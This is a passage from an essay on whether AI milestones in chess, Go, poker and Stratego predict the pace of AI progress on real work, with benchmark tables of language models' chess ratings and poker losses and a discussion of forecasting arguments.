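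If each project were a game between the agent and the professional, the chess rating formula would put the best agent 636 points behind in 2025 and 61 points behind 13 months later. That gain of 575 points compares with about 50 a year for chess programs. The comparison is loose, because the later score of 41 percent may mean that the agent does some kinds of project reliably and others not at all. Still, the gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI must progress more slowly on real work than it did on games.

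A defender of the argument can reply that freelance projects are among the easier kinds of work to automate, because each comes with a description of what the client wants and ends in a product that evaluators can compare with a professional's. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. Game milestones cannot show how long such changes take, because a program can reach them without any employer reorganizing its work.

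The reply makes it plausible that some work will take much longer than freelance projects. But the time chess and Go took is still a poor guide to how long a task takes with today's computers and methods.

### Cheap practice and methods that carry over

Shannon picked chess partly because it suits a digital computer. Games also let a program practice quickly, and the rules determine who won. The Stratego program Ataraxos learned from about 160 million games against itself, on a simulator that Sokota and colleagues built to run millions of steps a second. If a person had to spend an hour judging each attempt at some other task, judging 160 million attempts would take 80,000 working years.

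Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed", and write that their approach puts practical AI within reach for many of them. They mention financial markets, military conflict and negotiation as settings with hidden information, but a simulator for any of these would have to predict how people behave, which is much harder than applying the rules of Stratego.

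A success in one game predicts success in another only if the same method suits both. Alpha-beta search worked for checkers, chess and Othello but failed in Go. AlphaGo Zero's method carried over to chess but not to poker, and the methods that beat poker professionals could not handle Stratego. Large budgets did not make up for the lack of a suitable method in Stratego. According to Sokota and colleagues, industrial research on the game involved dozens of researchers over several years and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but the best humans stayed ahead until a far cheaper program beat one of them.

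Ataraxos's method has now worked in four games, which is good evidence that it is fairly general. But the researchers had to train new networks for each game, and the ones that play Stratego cannot play Hanabi.

### General language models at chess and poker

Large language models learn mainly from text and can attempt almost any task described to them, including games. Their results in games show how far a general system can lag behind specialized programs. In 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, launched Game Arena, where these models play each other. OpenAI's o3 won the arena's first chess exhibition that August, Chessdom reported. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* said that specialized programs such as the chess engine Stockfish would beat every leading general model "without a doubt".

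*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger tests of models available in February 2026. In chess, each pair of models played 40 games. Models received the position and the earlier moves as text, but no list of legal moves. A model lost the game if it failed four times in a row to give a legal move. In two-player no-limit hold 'em, each pair played 20,000 hands with duplicate deals. The chess ratings set the weakest model at zero, so they are not comparable with human ratings.

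| Model | Chess rating | Poker result (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −152 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +55 |
| o3 | 1009 | +297 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +466 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +271 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −192 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −949 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +128 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −101 |

Skill at chess hardly predicted skill at poker. The rank correlation between the two is only 0.16, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at chess but eighth of ten at poker, where it folded 44 percent of its big blinds to a raise. The poker results also depend heavily on one weak player, GPT-5 mini, which accounted for about two-thirds of all the losses and did worse than if it had folded every hand. Grok 4 came third largely by winning a lot from weak opponents, since it had a winning record against only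 three of the other nine.

The weaker models often had trouble following the rules of chess. DeepSeek V3.2 needed more than five extra attempts per game to find legal moves, and often more than ten, while the Gemini models needed fewer than one every five games. Most illegal moves came in the second half of the game, when positions no longer resembled well-known openings.

*LLM CHESS* (2025) allows a rough comparison between these models and people. It estimated o3's rating at 758 from games on a low reasoning setting against a chess engine at several weak levels. The benchmark describes this as slightly above average, though AI Impacts puts a beginner at about 800, probably because the two refer to different groups of players. Gemini 3 Pro was 316 points ahead of o3 in Game Arena. If that gap held on the *LLM CHESS* scale, Gemini 3 Pro would be rated about 1,075, more than 1,000 points below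 a master. General models were therefore still at a modest amateur level some 20 years after specialized programs passed the best humans in about 2006.

Language models are closer to top-level play in poker. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, a specialized program that the researchers describe as superhuman. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) used the same opponent to test whether written advice would help. Experienced players on the research team wrote a library of rules, and a conventional program selected those that applied to each decision.

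| Player | Loss to GTO Wizard AI (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,362 |
| Folding every hand | 646 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 |
| Slumbot, 2018 champion program | 194 |
| GPT-5.3 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 132 |
| Expert rules without a language model | 132 |
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | 57 |

GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 lost at about the same rate as Slumbot, a leading poker program eight years earlier. The rules and GPT-5.5 did equally well on their own and much better together. The 75 mbb/g difference is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably not luck.

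Playing against GTO Wizard AI makes the language models look better in one respect, because it profits from plain mistakes but does not adapt to exploit predictable habits. GPT-5.3 had an obvious habit of re-raising with only its very best hands when the other player raised first, so an alert opponent could fold whenever it re-raised. GPT-5.3 is probably far more exploitable than its losses here suggest.

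Some of the models' errors have little to do with strategy. GPT-5.3 misread about 2 percent of its hands, usually by getting wrong whether the two cards were the same suit. Li and colleagues describe a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a four and a seven but reasoned as if it had a king and a queen. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* also found a "knowing–doing" gap, in which a model's action does not match its reasoning.

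A general model can also try to write a specialized program instead of playing. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave language models one hour each to write a program that plays StarCraft. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, but its programs won only 7 percent of their games against three of the strongest human-written ones, whose programmers had far more than an hour. In Anthropic's November figures, the same model matched or beat professionals on about 21 percent of freelance projects. So games are not always easier than real work for a general system, which undermines the second premise of the argument for late dates.

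### Experts were wrong about Go and poker

The case for ignoring pessimists also has three premises:

1. Experts said that programs would need many decades to master Go and would probably never solve a game as large as full-scale poker.
2. Programs beat a top Go player and solved limit hold 'em within 20 years of those forecasts.
3. These mistakes are typical of expert pessimism about AI.

The third premise is doubtful because people remember these forecasts because they were wrong. In the two broad sets of forecasts for 2000 and 2010, every clear miss was too optimistic. Simon and Newell were 30 years too early about chess, and bridge programs still seem to be behind the best pairs. Chess and bridge are therefore as good a reason to dismiss optimists as Go is to dismiss pessimists.

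The broad sets of forecasts, however, covered only about ten years, mostly for games for which researchers already had a working method. Many disputes about AI concern longer periods and methods that nobody has found yet, so Go and poker are closer comparisons. Forecasts of "never" or "a hundred years" did badly for those two games.

A few famous failed forecasts don't show how often pessimism about AI is wrong, because people rarely quote the pessimists who turned out to be right. These failures are a good reason to distrust claims that AI will never reach a milestone, but no reason to expect it to do so soon.

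The reason for an expert's pessimism also matters. In Go, the obstacle was that nobody could write a good evaluation function, and learning from examples removed it. An expert might doubt that AI will soon run a company well for a different reason, which is that it can take years to tell good decisions from bad ones. Go programs always got the result of a game within minutes, so their success is weak evidence against that doubt.

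### Does AI cross the human range slowly?

The argument that there will be plenty of warning goes as follows:

1. Programs took decades to go from beginner to superhuman in chess, checkers and Go.
2. AI will cross the human range about as slowly in other skills.
3. People will notice while this is happening and have time to prepare.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, holds nearly the opposite view. Scott Alexander explains Yudkowsky's reasoning in the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. In brain structure and the amount of evolution required, the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse level to chimpanzee level might therefore match the average person one day and Einstein the next. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace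 (2015) describes the same idea in terms of jobs: AI would not spend years being "employable but cognitively limited".

Alexander had found this convincing and used Go as an example. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who gave it an 11-stone handicap, and 19 years later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Alexander changed his mind because of Katja Grace's evidence that chess and Go programs had mostly improved gradually, over decades.

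Grace argues that people with nearly identical brains can differ greatly in ability because everyone carries harmful mutations. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but that does not mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. The small biological difference between two people is therefore weak evidence of how much engineering it would take to get an AI from one person's level of skill to the other's.

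Alexander suggests another explanation, that human brains did not evolve for chess and the worst players are about as bad as anyone can be. AI Impacts' dates fit this, since the first complete chess program seems to have played at beginner level. If so, the human range covers almost every level of chess from the bottom up, and programs were bound to spend most of their time improving within it. But Alexander saw a problem with this explanation, because self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers, and driving uses abilities that brains did evolve for.

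The time AI takes to cross the range of human skill depends on its rate of improvement as well as the width of the range. In chess, the range runs from about 800 to Kasparov's 2851, or roughly 2,050 points. At 50 points a year, crossing it takes 41 years, not far from the 49 that AI Impacts estimates. One of Alexander's commenters attributed the slow, steady pace to the increasing computation needed to search deeper. A method that gained more from added computation would cross the same range sooner. At the pace of the freelance index, 2,050 points would take less than four years.

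Go shows how quickly the pace can change. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* places Crazy Stone and Zen, two of the best earlier programs, in the high amateur range and the first AlphaGo in the low professional range. Within two years of its first professional match, AlphaGo had gone from that level to clearly superhuman, which gave professionals little time to notice that it was overtaking them.

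The games in Grace's data may also be unusually slow cases. Another commenter on Alexander's post observed that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance, which rules out tasks like adding up spreadsheets. If computers crossed the range of human ability at some skill in a few months, there would be few contests and little data, whereas chess has 50 years of both. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* also reports that some programs had faced only expert humans, so nobody knows when they passed beginners.

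Some AI systems have moved through the human range faster. AI Impacts (2020) found that image classifiers took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, which is only part of the range. In poker, GPT-4 lost twice as fast as a player who folds every hand. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost 160 mbb/g, close to the 147 mbb/g that four specialists lost to Libratus in 2017. The two losses do not show equal skill, because the opponents were different and a good human would probably find and exploit GPT-5.3's habits. Still, GPT models covered a large part of the human range much faster than chess programs did.

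None of these crossings happened in a day or close to it. The evidence fits a range from a few years to several decades, depending on the method and resources, so both the second premise and Yudkowsky's illustration are too confident.

Even slow progress toward a milestone may not give much useful warning. Go programs improved in public for decades, yet in 2014 one of the field's leading programmers still expected a win to take about ten more years, and it took two. In October 2025, the freelance index showed agents failing at 97.5 percent of the projects, with no earlier scores to indicate a trend. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that organizations change slowly, people may have more time to prepare for the effects of such progress than they had to anticipate the progress itself.
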